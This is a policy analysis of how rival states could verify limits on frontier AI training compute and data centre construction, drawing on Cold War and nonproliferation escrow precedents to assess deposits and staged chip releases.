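Training a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to its first Gemini models. In a whistleblower programme, inspectors would meet staff regularly and in private, show them parts of their employer's declarations, and reward anyone who reported a false declaration. In interviews, inspectors would ask agreed questions and look for inconsistencies in the answers. Intelligence agencies would recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers, without needing consent.

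These methods need little new technology. They also protect the technical methods, because a state needs people to tamper with a sensor, and those people could reveal it. But people who know about a breach also know other secrets, which an inspector may hear too. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow list of questions.

Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three of their six layers. Harack and colleagues think information from people is too unreliable for an agreement to depend on, and would use it alongside hardware checks. Counting three separate layers is justified only if they fail independently. If each independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5 per cent. But a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews,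 and would be harder for spies to penetrate. AI is also reducing the number of people a developer needs, and when models write most of the code, fewer engineers are in a position to notice that something is wrong.

### How soon could each method be ready?

| Method | State today | Time to set up | What else it may reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | In use | None | Little |
| Inspectors and cameras | Ready, if the host agrees | Almost none | Layout of sites and location of chips |
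| Register of new chips | Feasible with today's suppliers | No firm estimate | Size and growth of a country's stock |
| Power sensors and network taps | Laboratory tests and pilots | Several months at best, according to Harack and colleagues | Level of activity, and the data itself if a tap stores it |
| Re-running sampled work | Pilots | Depends on building a trusted cluster | Models, code and data, if the cluster leaks |
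| Secure processor beside each chip | Design | Under two years to design and test one version, then fitting, according to Scher and Thiergart | Little, if it works |
| New features inside chips | Early versions on sale | Several years, according to Harack and colleagues | Little, if they are secure |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready, if the host agrees | Short | Other secrets that staff know |
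| Intelligence | In use | None | Anything the agents find |

Estimates of how soon the technical methods could be ready differ, in large part because building a device takes less time than making it withstand a government that wants to fool it. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of methods to take years of research, and Baker and colleagues expect a capable state to get round the technical layers until that research makes substantial progress. Even Harack and colleagues rate rules for data centre computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think full-scale checks would need at least a year of preparation, and perhaps a few years.

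Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor or tap on every AI chip, which would mean making and fitting millions of them. Amodo, an engineering firm, is testing network taps and re-running on one rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring devices to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team is trying to defeat the devices and will publish its findings, including the failures.

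Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that monitors already know of. Under the plan they assess, every chip goes into a monitored facility, and inspectors switch off any whose activity they can't identify. This method is the readiest in engineering terms, because it would work with today's technology. It fits Scher and Thiergart's point that physical access can often make up for missing devices. But it would be among the hardest to get a government to accept, because the United States and China would each have to let foreigners cut the power to its most valuable computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave questions of law and sovereignty aside, and they don't consider how two rivals would check each other's enforcement.

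Two groups have urged governments to work on verification now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues doubt whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they want the United States to speed up work on verification so that it has the option. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

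### Why it is hard to prove that nothing happened

A ceiling on training compute is a promise not to train very large models, and it is hard for a state to prove that it has kept that promise. A state can prove that it has trained such a model by showing it, but to prove that it hasn't, it would have to open every place where it could have trained one, and a suspicious rival could always think of another.

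Harack and colleagues describe three ways in which inspectors deal with this. They turn as much as possible into positive claims, such as "these chips are here and did this work". They look for gaps and contradictions in the declarations. And they use the fact that compute is finite:

unexplained compute = total compute available − work that inspectors have confirmed

If a rival has 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors confirm 95 per cent of their work, the unconfirmed remainder is equivalent to 100,000 chips running full time. That limits the size of any forbidden run but doesn't rule one out. The limit is only as accurate as the figure for total compute, and secret chips would be missing from both the total and the remainder.

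For that reason, Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement is most likely to fail because of hidden chips. They compared eight proposals, including those of Baker, Harack, Scher and their co-authors, and found that overall the proposals focused more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones. Scher and Thiergart propose following the supply chain. This is a good approach for the future, because a secret site that can't get new chips falls further behind each year, but it doesn't find chips hidden before the agreement began. The risk is therefore greatest in the first few years, when the hidden chips are still worth using and the monitors are least experienced.

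### Do better checks expose more secrets?

War on the Rocks argued in August 2026 that the problems of verification make one another worse. A state restricts the evidence it provides because inspections can expose secrets, and this leaves doubts. Better AI analysis can settle some of them, but it also reveals more secrets from the same records. Domestic opponents of the deal then cite the remaining doubts to demand even more access, as happened over inspections for a nuclear test ban in 1963.

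According to the article, even harmless-looking records might be revealing. A series of certificates that a laboratory stayed within the limit could show how often it runs large experiments, and reports of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. A rival can also store such records and analyse them again in five years with better AI, so a state can't be sure today how much they will reveal.

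Designers of verification tools reply that nobody has to see the evidence behind a check. Amodo calls its approach structured transparency. The parties agree on a few narrow claims, such as "these chips are only doing inference", and the system tests those without revealing models, training data or customers' information. In Harack and colleagues' scheme, a developer's data centre produces codes that commit it to a particular record of its work. The developer then sends the record, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and guard. Computers there confirm that the record matches the codes, test it against the rules and release only the result. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing anything else, could in theory remove the need for a neutral site, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say these proofs still take too much computing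 for all but narrow uses.

This meets part of the objection. A certificate that arrives every Monday and always confirms the laboratory's compliance reveals almost nothing about the timing of experiments. But when a certificate does not confirm compliance, a broken sensor, a software fault and a real breach may look alike. Someone then has to examine the logs or visit the site, which exposes the information the system was built to protect. The number of false alarms may therefore matter as much to a government as the number of breaches the system catches.

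The neutral data centre is also still an idea. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The British pilot with Anthropic shows that confidential tests can work when both parties want them to, but nobody has tried them yet between rivals.

### Detection times in the earlier example

Nuclear inspectors can use the amount of uranium a state holds and the speed of its enrichment plants to work out how often to visit. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can do the same for AI, because the link between training compute and capability is poorly understood. The sources also give the sizes of site that outsiders could detect, but almost never how long detection would take. However, the latest day on which detection would still be useful can be calculated from the length of a forbidden training run.

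In the earlier example, two rivals promised not to train above 10^27 FLOP, one was tempted by a run of 10^28, and the other needed 60 days to respond. At the same speed per chip as before, the deadlines are:

| Chips used for the forbidden run | Run ends on day | Latest useful day of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000, hidden | 2,894 | 2,834 |
| 1 million, hidden | 289 | 229 |
| All 2 million in service | 145 | 85 |
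| All 4 million, after construction | 72 | 12 |

The first two rows use the largest secret site that Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out and their rough total for unaccounted chips. A run on 100,000 hidden chips would take almost eight years, which gives spies and whistleblowers plenty of time to expose it. Better methods would shorten the run. If compute needs halve every eight months, as assumed earlier, a cheat who starts two years into the agreement would finish in about a year. A million chips held by one country would be more dangerous, but they would need at least a gigawatt of power at the H100's efficiency, which would be very hard to hide. Spreading them over a hundred small sites would make them harder to spot but also harder to combine.

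If inspectors check declared chips every v days and need j days to judge the evidence, a breach can go unnoticed for up to v + j days. If they checked every two months and took three weeks to judge the results, that would be at most 81 days, just inside the deadline of day 85. They could do this by visiting sites and testing logs, provided the logs were reliable. To meet the deadline of day 12, they would have to check every week and reach a verdict in five days.

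A rival might also expel the inspectors on the first day. Baker and colleagues would treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, so detection would be immediate. The response would take effect on day 60, before even the fastest run was finished. A clever cheat would more likely blame a technical fault. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other side should then ask for an explanation, investigate, and, if still unsatisfied, demand a temporary shutdown. Each step takes days, and with 4 million chips running there are only 12 days to spare. Weekly checks on that many chips would require automatic monitoring at every large site, and the devices for it are still being tested one rack at a time.

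## What happened when construction money or materials were held back pending an agreement?

The more chips a cheater can bring into service, the less time the other side has to catch it. One way to keep extra capacity out of service is to hold back the money or parts for it until there is an agreement. Governments have tried this with missile defences, reactors and uranium, using three methods.

| Device | Who holds the money or goods | If the agreement works | If it fails |
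| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve fund | The party that would spend it | The money stays unspent | The owner builds |
| Deposit | A third party | The owner gets it back, or exchanges it for something agreed | The terms decide who gets it |
| Step-by-step release | The supplier | The next delivery arrives | Deliveries stop |

A reserve fund works mainly as a threat, since its owner loses little except time. With a deposit, the owner gives up control of the money or material from the first day. When deliveries are released in steps, the supplier keeps some leverage until the last one, but so does a customer that can restart whatever it agreed to stop.

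### The Nike-X reserve

In 1966 the US Army was developing Nike-X, a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. The Soviet Union had begun building a missile defence around Moscow, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start building too. On 6 December they asked President Johnson for $800 million in the next budget towards a $10 billion system protecting 25 cities, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966). Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, wanted to begin on factories for the proven components immediately because of the lead time.

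Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the system would be useless against the Soviet Union. In a draft memorandum to Johnson, he estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans. The 25-city system would cut that to 15 million if the Soviet Union did not respond, but only to 90 million if it added 200 missiles.

Congress had just voted about $168 million to prepare for production of a missile defence, the first such money since 1959. McNamara told Johnson that about 40 per cent of Congress would side with the senators who favoured the defence and 25 per cent would oppose it. Johnson kept asking whether there was a middle course.

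Johnson met the Chiefs and a group of scientists on 4 January 1967. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, opposed building the system but suggested that the budget might include some items with long lead times to strengthen the American position in talks. McNamara agreed that a small system might help the talks but warned that it would be almost impossible to stop ("once you start you are pregnant"), according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967).

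President Eisenhower had earlier held back such money. In 1959 Congress provided $137 million to begin producing an earlier system, Nike-Zeus, and he left it unspent until tests showed whether the system worked. McNamara later judged that most of a Nike-Zeus system would have needed replacing almost before it was ready.

Johnson tied the new money to diplomacy instead of tests. In his *Annual Budget Message to the Congress, Fiscal Year 1968*, sent on 24 January, Johnson (1967) promised to continue developing Nike-X, take no action yet to deploy it, and open discussions with the Soviet Union. If those discussions failed, the government would reconsider. The budget included about $375 million for production in case the government decided to deploy. That was half of one per cent of planned defence spending, and less than half of what the Chiefs had wanted for the first year.

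The money was a budget reserve, not a legal escrow, because no third party held it and the Soviet Union had no claim on it. Johnson set no deadline for the talks and did not say what would count as failure. With the reserve, the government could start production without waiting for another budget.

### Waiting for Moscow

The Soviet ambassador had shown interest in talks in December, before Johnson announced the reserve. At the end of February the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to exchange views on both offensive and defensive weapons. But American officials still disagreed about what to propose. On 14 March the Joint Chiefs wanted to preserve American superiority, while McNamara doubted that anyone could define it, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the Johnson years. The United States invited the Soviet Union to start talks in Moscow on 12 April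 anyway, and got no answer.

When Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June, he told him he had held back on missile defence to leave room for talks. He repeatedly asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials, but Kosygin wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first, according to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* (Read, 1967).

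Kosygin had other reasons to be unimpressed. In the same budget that held back Nike-X, Johnson had begun buying Poseidon, a submarine missile designed partly to get through Soviet missile defences, and had promised to maintain "decisive strategic superiority". McNamara had also said publicly that offensive missiles were cheaper than defences, so Johnson was threatening to build a system that his own defence secretary thought the Soviet Union could overcome for less money. Kosygin told Johnson that McNamara's statement had shocked him.

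Meanwhile, pressure at home was growing. On 17 June China tested its first thermonuclear bomb, and a congressional committee estimated that China could have missiles able to reach the United States by the early 1970s. On 27 July the Chiefs argued that a decision to build would either get the Soviet Union to negotiate or show that it wasn't serious about negotiating (Poole 2012, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968*).

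A week later, Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, passed on McNamara's advice to stress to the press that the government's decisions had not delayed deployment at all, because Nike-X was still in development. Rostow reported that McNamara believed the first production orders would make sense only in December (Rostow, 1967, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*).

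The man who gave this advice on defending the policy had also argued for it, so it isn't neutral evidence. In late 1966 McNamara himself had written that production might feasibly begin alongside development, and Wheeler had wanted factories by then. But the technical problems were real. One of the two interceptors was still being designed, and tests of the main components in the Pacific were not due to start until 1969. Waiting probably did the United States little harm, so the reserve was easy for Johnson to accept, and the Soviet Union had little reason to see the delay as a concession.

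### The Sentinel decision

On 18 September McNamara announced that the United States would build a "thin" missile defence, later named Sentinel, at a cost of about $5 billion. He spent most of the speech arguing against missile defences. He said the system was meant to protect against China, and warned of a "mad momentum" that would create pressure to expand it.

A few days earlier, McNamara had explained the decision to Canada's defence minister, Paul Hellyer. He said the government had publicly linked its use of the money to the outcome of talks with the Soviet Union, but he justified going ahead by the Chinese threat and a design that was now ready for production, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also said the United States would press the Soviet Union for talks again that week. The government therefore went ahead for reasons other than the condition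 Johnson had set in January, and before any talks had begun.

The purpose had also changed. In January Johnson had mentioned protecting American missiles. By September the main aim was to protect the population against China, with the defence of missiles as a possible addition. The Chiefs and senior senators called the system a first step towards a large defence against the Soviet Union. Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon at the time, wrote in Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006) that the early construction looked just as it would have for that larger defence. A rival watching the building sites could not have told which system the United States was building.

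Johnson wrote to Kosygin again in January and May 1968. On 1 July he announced that the two countries had agreed to talks, which the Soviet Union proposed to open in Geneva on 30 September. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, and the talks didn't begin until late 1969, under President Nixon. They led to the ABM Treaty of 1972.

The Soviet Union put off talks while the United States waited, then agreed to them nine months after the United States decided to build Sentinel. The Chiefs could cite this sequence, but the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons explains the timing at least as well. In 1967 the American ambassador in Moscow predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid such talks until it had finished negotiating that treaty, and Johnson announced the agreement to hold talks on the day the treaty opened for signature. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency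 also credited progress on the treaty and calmer conditions in the Middle East with improving relations.

The reserve gave Johnson almost eight months in which he neither rejected missile defence nor started building it. That delay had some value, because McNamara had warned how hard it would be to stop building once it began. There is no good evidence that the reserve brought the talks any closer.

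### Reactor parts in exchange for inspections

The United States tried step-by-step release with North Korea. In 1994 North Korea had a small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon and about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. On 21 October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze the reactor and related plants and eventually dismantle them. In return it would get two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. It would also get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of these was running.

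An international consortium, which the United States, South Korea and Japan set up in 1995, was to supply the reactors and would keep the most sensitive parts until late in the project. The main steps were:

1. North Korea freezes its plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor the freeze.
2. The oil deliveries begin, and the consortium starts building.
3. The consortium finishes "a significant portion" of the project, without the key nuclear components.
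4. North Korea complies fully with its inspection agreement, and the IAEA checks how much nuclear material it has made.
5. The consortium delivers the key nuclear components.
6. North Korea finishes dismantling its old plants by the time both new reactors are complete.

The trigger was more precise than Johnson's because a December 1995 supply agreement defined "a significant portion" by a list of stages, such as delivering the turbines for the first reactor and preparing its building for the nuclear equipment. Either side could visit the site and see whether the turbines had arrived.

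But the two sides still argued about when the inspections should begin. The IAEA expected its checks to take three to four years, so American officials wanted North Korea to start cooperating well before the parts were due. North Korea answered that construction had not yet reached the agreed stage. The project was years late by then, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactor foundations until August 2002.

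In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea denied admitting this. The framework froze the plutonium plants but dealt with enrichment only indirectly, through an earlier declaration by the two Koreas that banned enrichment plants. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The consortium formally ended the project in 2006.

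Withholding the key components worked as designed. North Korea never received them, and Yongbyon produced no new plutonium for eight years. But North Korea had kept its reactor and fuel rods, and it had the reactor running again by February 2003, about two months after it removed the inspectors' seals. The new reactors were its incentive to stay in the deal, and the consortium would have needed years to finish them.

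### Iranian uranium in Turkey

In 2009 Iran needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. The United States, Russia, France and the IAEA proposed that Iran send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad and receive finished fuel in return. The 1,200 kilograms was roughly three quarters of Iran's stock, and the rest would have been too little for a bomb, even after further enrichment. Iran feared that it would hand over the uranium and never get the fuel.

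A deposit in a third country could deal with that fear. In April 2010 President Obama wrote to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, urging Brazil to impress on Iran the opportunity to "escrow" its uranium in Turkey while others made the fuel. On 17 May Iran, Turkey and Brazil issued the Tehran Declaration, which set out these terms:

- Turkey would hold the 1,200 kilograms, which would remain Iran's property, and Iran and the IAEA could send observers.
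- Iran would deliver the uranium within a month, once the other parties to the exchange had committed themselves to it.
- Those parties would supply 120 kilograms of reactor fuel within a year.
- If they did not respect the terms, Turkey would return the uranium at Iran's request.

The uranium never left Iran. The day after the declaration, the United States announced that the major powers had agreed on a draft of new sanctions. The United Nations Security Council adopted the sanctions on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. On the same day the United States, France and Russia sent the IAEA their objections to the declaration.

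They objected mainly to what it left out. Iran had gone on enriching since the first proposal, so 1,200 kilograms was now only about half of its stock, and the rest could be enough for a bomb if Iran enriched it further. Since February Iran had also been enriching some uranium to almost 20 per cent, which is much closer to weapons grade, and it intended to continue. Brazil and Turkey felt misled, because they had obtained the quantity Obama named in the letter. Their complaint about the American position was fair, but it doesn't answer the objection that the deposit would no longer leave Iran with too little uranium for a bomb.

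Nobody carried out the declaration, so it doesn't show whether Turkey would have been a reliable holder. Turkey might have faced a hard decision if a technical problem had delayed the fuel. Iran could then have demanded its uranium back, and the declaration named nobody to judge whether the other parties had broken the terms.

### What made the conditions clear or disputable

A condition is clearest when it refers to something people can see, such as whether a turbine has reached a building site, rather than to a judgment, such as whether talks have been "unsuccessful". Johnson could have named a date, as NATO later did for its missiles in Europe. A promise to start production on 1 October unless talks had opened would have given Kosygin a deadline. It would also have made spending the money for another reason more awkward for Johnson, but it would have committed him to building a system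 that McNamara thought pointless.

Even a visible event can be a poor trigger if a slow task has to come before it. The Agreed Framework required inspections before the key components were delivered, but the parties never agreed to start inspecting early enough to allow for three or four years of checking.

In all three cases, a party also continued related work that the terms didn't cover. The United States bought Poseidon missiles, North Korea pursued uranium enrichment, and Iran enriched more uranium to a higher level. This did more damage than vague wording about releasing the money or materials. A Soviet statement in early 1967 complained that one side's build-up of offensive missiles drove the other to strengthen its defences. From that point of view, an American pause in missile defence alone did not address the problem.

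The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided some of these weaknesses. It capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, so Iran could not loosen the limit by enriching more. Iran shipped over 11 tonnes to Russia that December, and the main sanctions relief followed in January 2016, after the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed steps. But clear conditions did not keep either side to the deal, as the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran exceeded the cap in July 2019.

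## Could escrow support a limit on data centre construction?

When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, it had placed nothing with a third party that it could forfeit. An escrow arrangement for AI would make each side hand over something it would lose by cheating, or wait for something it wants. Nobody appears to have published a plan for putting data centre construction money in escrow, so a design has to draw on the general logic of deposits and on proposals that use escrow for other purposes.

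### The nearest existing proposals

The closest proposal is in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. One option is for the United States to hand money, other assets or computing resources to a third party, and get them back only if it keeps its word. Patell and Guest call this speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today. The arrangement would restrain how a country uses powerful AI, but would not limit how many data centres it builds.

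Their analysis explains why the money has to be at risk. A government that spends $10 billion only to show its good intentions proves little, because one that planned to exploit its advantage would spend the same to avoid being attacked first. Once the money is spent, it no longer affects what either kind of government prefers to do. A $10 billion deposit gives both a continuing reason to keep the promise, because they lose the money only if they break it.

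Other proposals put chips at risk. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while their stock of chips kept growing. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only while the other kept sending encrypted "continue" messages, and each could destroy the other's data centres after a breach.

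*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests "compute bonds", which are computing time that AI agents would deposit and would lose if they broke a contract. The scheme has no role for states or developers, and the paper leaves the detailed design to later work.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge among researchers at the laboratories to walk out together once an agreed condition was met. This is an assurance contract, in which nobody has to act until enough others have signed. Deposits could start the same way, with a bank collecting money from each company and returning all of it unless every named rival had paid by a set date, so no company would have to go first.

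AI developers forfeit nothing if they break the promises they have made so far. A Carnegie Endowment primer describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer applies specified safeguards, or delays a model, if tests show a dangerous capability. By mid-2024 sixteen companies had said they would adopt such frameworks, mostly as voluntary policies. MIRI's draft treaty provides for penalties, including sanctions, restrictions on assets and, as a last resort, force. But the other parties would have to organise these after a breach, whereas an escrow holder would already have the deposit.

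### What each party would hand over

The table shows one way to apply the three methods to data centres.

| | Reserve fund | Forfeitable deposit | Step-by-step release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What goes into escrow | Construction money, perhaps with turbines and transformers in storage | Cash, bonds or gold, or working chips in another country | New chips, equipment deliveries, grid connections |
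| Holder | The builder, or a bank with fixed instructions | A neutral bank or state | A sealed warehouse, the chip maker or the electricity utility |
| What releases it | Talks fail by a named date, or inspectors report that the rival is building | The agreement ends and inspectors report no breach | Each clean inspection report frees the next batch |
| Who settles a dispute | The inspectors, on measurements that both sides can see | A panel with a neutral chair | The inspectors, with an appeal to the panel |

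A third party can control equipment orders and grid connections even though they can't be physically deposited with it. A turbine buyer can sign its delivery contract over to the escrow holder, which then tells the manufacturer whether to ship. A utility can build the line to a site and leave it switched off until it receives the inspectors' report.

### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose that cheating is worth G to a party that gets away with it, and that the other side catches a cheat in time with probability p. A cheat caught in time gains nothing and loses its deposit, D. The expected gain from cheating is then (1 − p)G − pD, and cheating doesn't pay when

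D ≥ G(1 − p)/p

The next table uses an invented figure of $50 billion for G. For scale, it compares each deposit with the combined capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026, about $2 billion a day.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Smallest deposit | Equivalent spending by the four companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | $5.6 billion | 3 days |
| 0.5 | $50 billion | 25 days |
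| 0.1 | $450 billion | 7 months |

The deposit can therefore be smallest where verification already works well. A modest deposit might deter a company from building a gigawatt data centre, because satellites would find it. A forbidden training run on installed chips is harder to detect, so deterring it could require a deposit many times larger, even if the company stood to gain no more from it.

The formula leaves out several things that change the answer. One is that a deposit can punish even a breach discovered too late to stop. If q is the chance that the cheat is ever caught, the condition becomes D ≥ G(1 − p)/q. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.9, the minimum deposit falls from $50 billion to about $28 billion. In Patell and Guest's model, the cheat always keeps its gain and loses its deposit, so the deposit must be at least as large as the gain.

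A party that cheats also loses the benefits of the agreement if the other side abandons it. If those benefits are worth $20 billion and the chance of detection is 50%, a $30 billion deposit deters cheating as much as a $50 billion deposit would on its own.

False findings against honest parties raise the required deposit. If inspectors make them with probability f, an honest party expects to lose fD, and the deposit has to be at least G(1 − p)/(p − f). With p at 0.5 and f at 0.05, that is about $56 billion, and an honest party should expect to lose $2.8 billion of it. No deposit would deter cheating if inspectors accused honest parties as often as they caught cheats.

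### Gains without a limit, and deposits that can be taken back

Some governments may value a lead in AI at far more than $50 billion. If G is $10 trillion, deterrence requires a deposit of $101 billion even when the chance of timely detection is 99 per cent, and $1.1 trillion when it is 90 per cent. A party that thinks the winner takes everything puts no upper limit on G, so no finite deposit deters it unless it is certain to be caught in time.

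A deposit may also deter cheating less as AI improves. Patell and Guest point out that a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A change of government raises a similar problem, because the next leader may value cheating more than the leader who agreed the sum did.

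The other weakness is that a state may be able to take its deposit back. If it succeeds with probability s, the deposit has to be at least

D ≥ G(1 − p)/(p(1 − s))

At p = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the required deposit rises from $50 billion to $250 billion, and it grows without limit as s approaches 1. A government can order banks in its own territory to return its money, and a state with a decisive lead in AI might recover assets elsewhere by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed a breach, so that the cheat would have to attack its rival and the holder at the same time. If the assets were money, the holder could immediately pay it out to others.

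Holding the escrow in dollars would expose China to more risk than the United States. Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and China would expect the United States to be able to do the same to a Chinese deposit. China would probably insist on gold, or on a currency and a bank that the United States could not control.

### Why ready money is a weak reserve

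A reserve fund would give a builder the money to respond if its rival started building, as the Nike-X reserve was meant to do for missile defence. But the money wouldn't move the builder up the queue for turbines and transformers.

Suppose a rival already has a building and power equipment, and can open a large site in eight months. The other side notices after two months and releases its fund at once. If it has only money, it will wait at least another 18 months for even small gas turbines, and finish a year or more behind. If it also has a building and the same equipment in storage, it can finish in month ten, two months behind. The reserve therefore has to contain the things that take a long time to obtain, as well as cash, to be a convincing threat.

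However, buying those items early weakens the restraint. A party with turbines, transformers and an empty building has cut its breakout time from years to about eight months. Its rival can't tell whether that party is preparing to respond or to cheat, so it has good reason to stock up too, and both could complete most of the preparation needed to break the limit while still honouring it.

As a possible compromise, each side could keep the equipment with long lead times under seal while a third party holds one essential component. Chips suit this purpose best, because a powered building can't be used for training without them and they would be harder to replace than a gas turbine. But they would lose value faster than turbines or transformers. Two million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $60 billion and, over a five-year life, would lose $12 billion a year in a warehouse.

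Even a fully stocked reserve helps only against a breach of the construction limit. If the rival trains a forbidden model on chips it already has, the run may finish in five months, before a data centre built from the reserve opens.

### Releasing chips in stages

Several researchers have proposed making the supply of chips depend on compliance. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI should be able to import advanced chips, and that governments should stop companies from accumulating these chips if the companies refuse oversight. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which new chips go only to monitored data centres. A construction agreement could likewise release each quarter's chips only after an inspection finds no violations.

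The small number of suppliers makes this practical. According to Belfield, each nuclear-related good under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies.

The threat to stop deliveries is strongest when the customer expects many more chips. If a country's stock would otherwise double every year, then a year after a cut-off it would have half the chips it expected. A limit on construction removes most of that growth and so most of the threat. A country whose stock stays at 2 million chips would need only replacements, about 400,000 a year if chips last five years. If the supplier stopped sending these, the country would still have 1.6 million chips a year later, and it could have finished a forbidden run long before then.

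The rule is also hard to apply equally. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and could offer to relax those restrictions in stages. China has no comparable control over American chip supplies. For the arrangement to bind both sides, each would have to send its new chips, including those from its own factories, through a warehouse that neither controls. American companies would then have to wait for foreign inspectors' permission to use chips they had bought at home.

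### What escrow could do in the earlier example

In the running example, each rival needs 145 days to complete a forbidden run on its 2 million chips in service, or 72 days once it adds the 2 million under construction. The other side discovers the run on day 30, and its response arrives 60 days later, on day 90.

Escrow is most useful for the second 2 million chips. If a third party stores them, the cheat can use only the chips in service, and the response arrives 55 days before the run ends. If the cheat raided the warehouse, the run would still last until about day 117, even if its buildings were ready and it installed all the stolen chips within three months. The raid would reveal the breach at once, so a 60-day response would take effect on day 60.

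For chips already in service, a cash deposit only makes cheating more expensive. It doesn't slow a prohibited training run, and a government that thinks the model is worth more than the deposit will go ahead.

Moving some of those chips abroad would do more. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could house them in a jurisdiction where it has little control and use them remotely, so they could stay on deposit indefinitely without lying idle. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. Harack and colleagues propose that rivals move computing power to neutral data centres gradually and in lockstep, so that each step reassures the other side and gives both more to lose by leaving the agreement.

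If each rival in the example moved 1 million chips, a forbidden run on the million left at home would take 289 days. But a site for 1 million H100-equivalents needs roughly 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts, and a neutral country would have to build it. The agreement to limit construction would therefore start by allowing two of the world's largest data centres, and the chips could stay at home for years while the hosts waited for power equipment. Owners would also worry about spies, since Harack and colleagues know of no public, robust solution to such a site's security problems.

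Chips could instead stay where they are and need a regularly renewed licence to run. If the rival issues the licences, the owner loses the use of its chips when it leaves the agreement, but the rival can also switch them off for political reasons. If several parties must approve each licence, each has a veto. The flexHEG design could apply such rules automatically, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that refuse to continue training once a model passes a set threshold. This works only for chips that have the device. As *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out, a party willing to break the rules openly would move its work to chips without one, and nearly all chips today lack it.

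### Who would hold the deposit and rule on a breach?

A neutral state is the obvious holder for large assets, but it would gain some power over both depositors. Harack and colleagues note that a host can always seize a site in its territory by force. They suggest spreading neutral data centres for verification over several countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. It makes sense to spread deposits over several countries too.

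The holder also has to be willing to act. Forethought doubts that China would carry out the threat in Plan A if the United States cheated, because the United States would destroy China's data centres in return. Under the plan, China would have 20 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States 35 per cent. Each country would also keep some chips in storage that the threat doesn't cover, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. After mutual destruction, China would have only a tenth as much computing power as the United States, down from about half, so enforcing the deal would weaken China's relative position.

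A cash deposit avoids this problem because the injured party loses nothing by taking it. If the rules award the money to that party, it even has a reason to enforce them, but also a reason to make false accusations. A safer rule would pay it only the cost of its response and send the rest to a purpose that neither side controls.

Existing plans for AI agreements offer little guidance on who decides. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the institution that settles disputes and imposes penalties as a separate component of an agreement, and study only the technical checks. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for describing the monitoring and the threat of destruction in detail but including no actual decision procedures.

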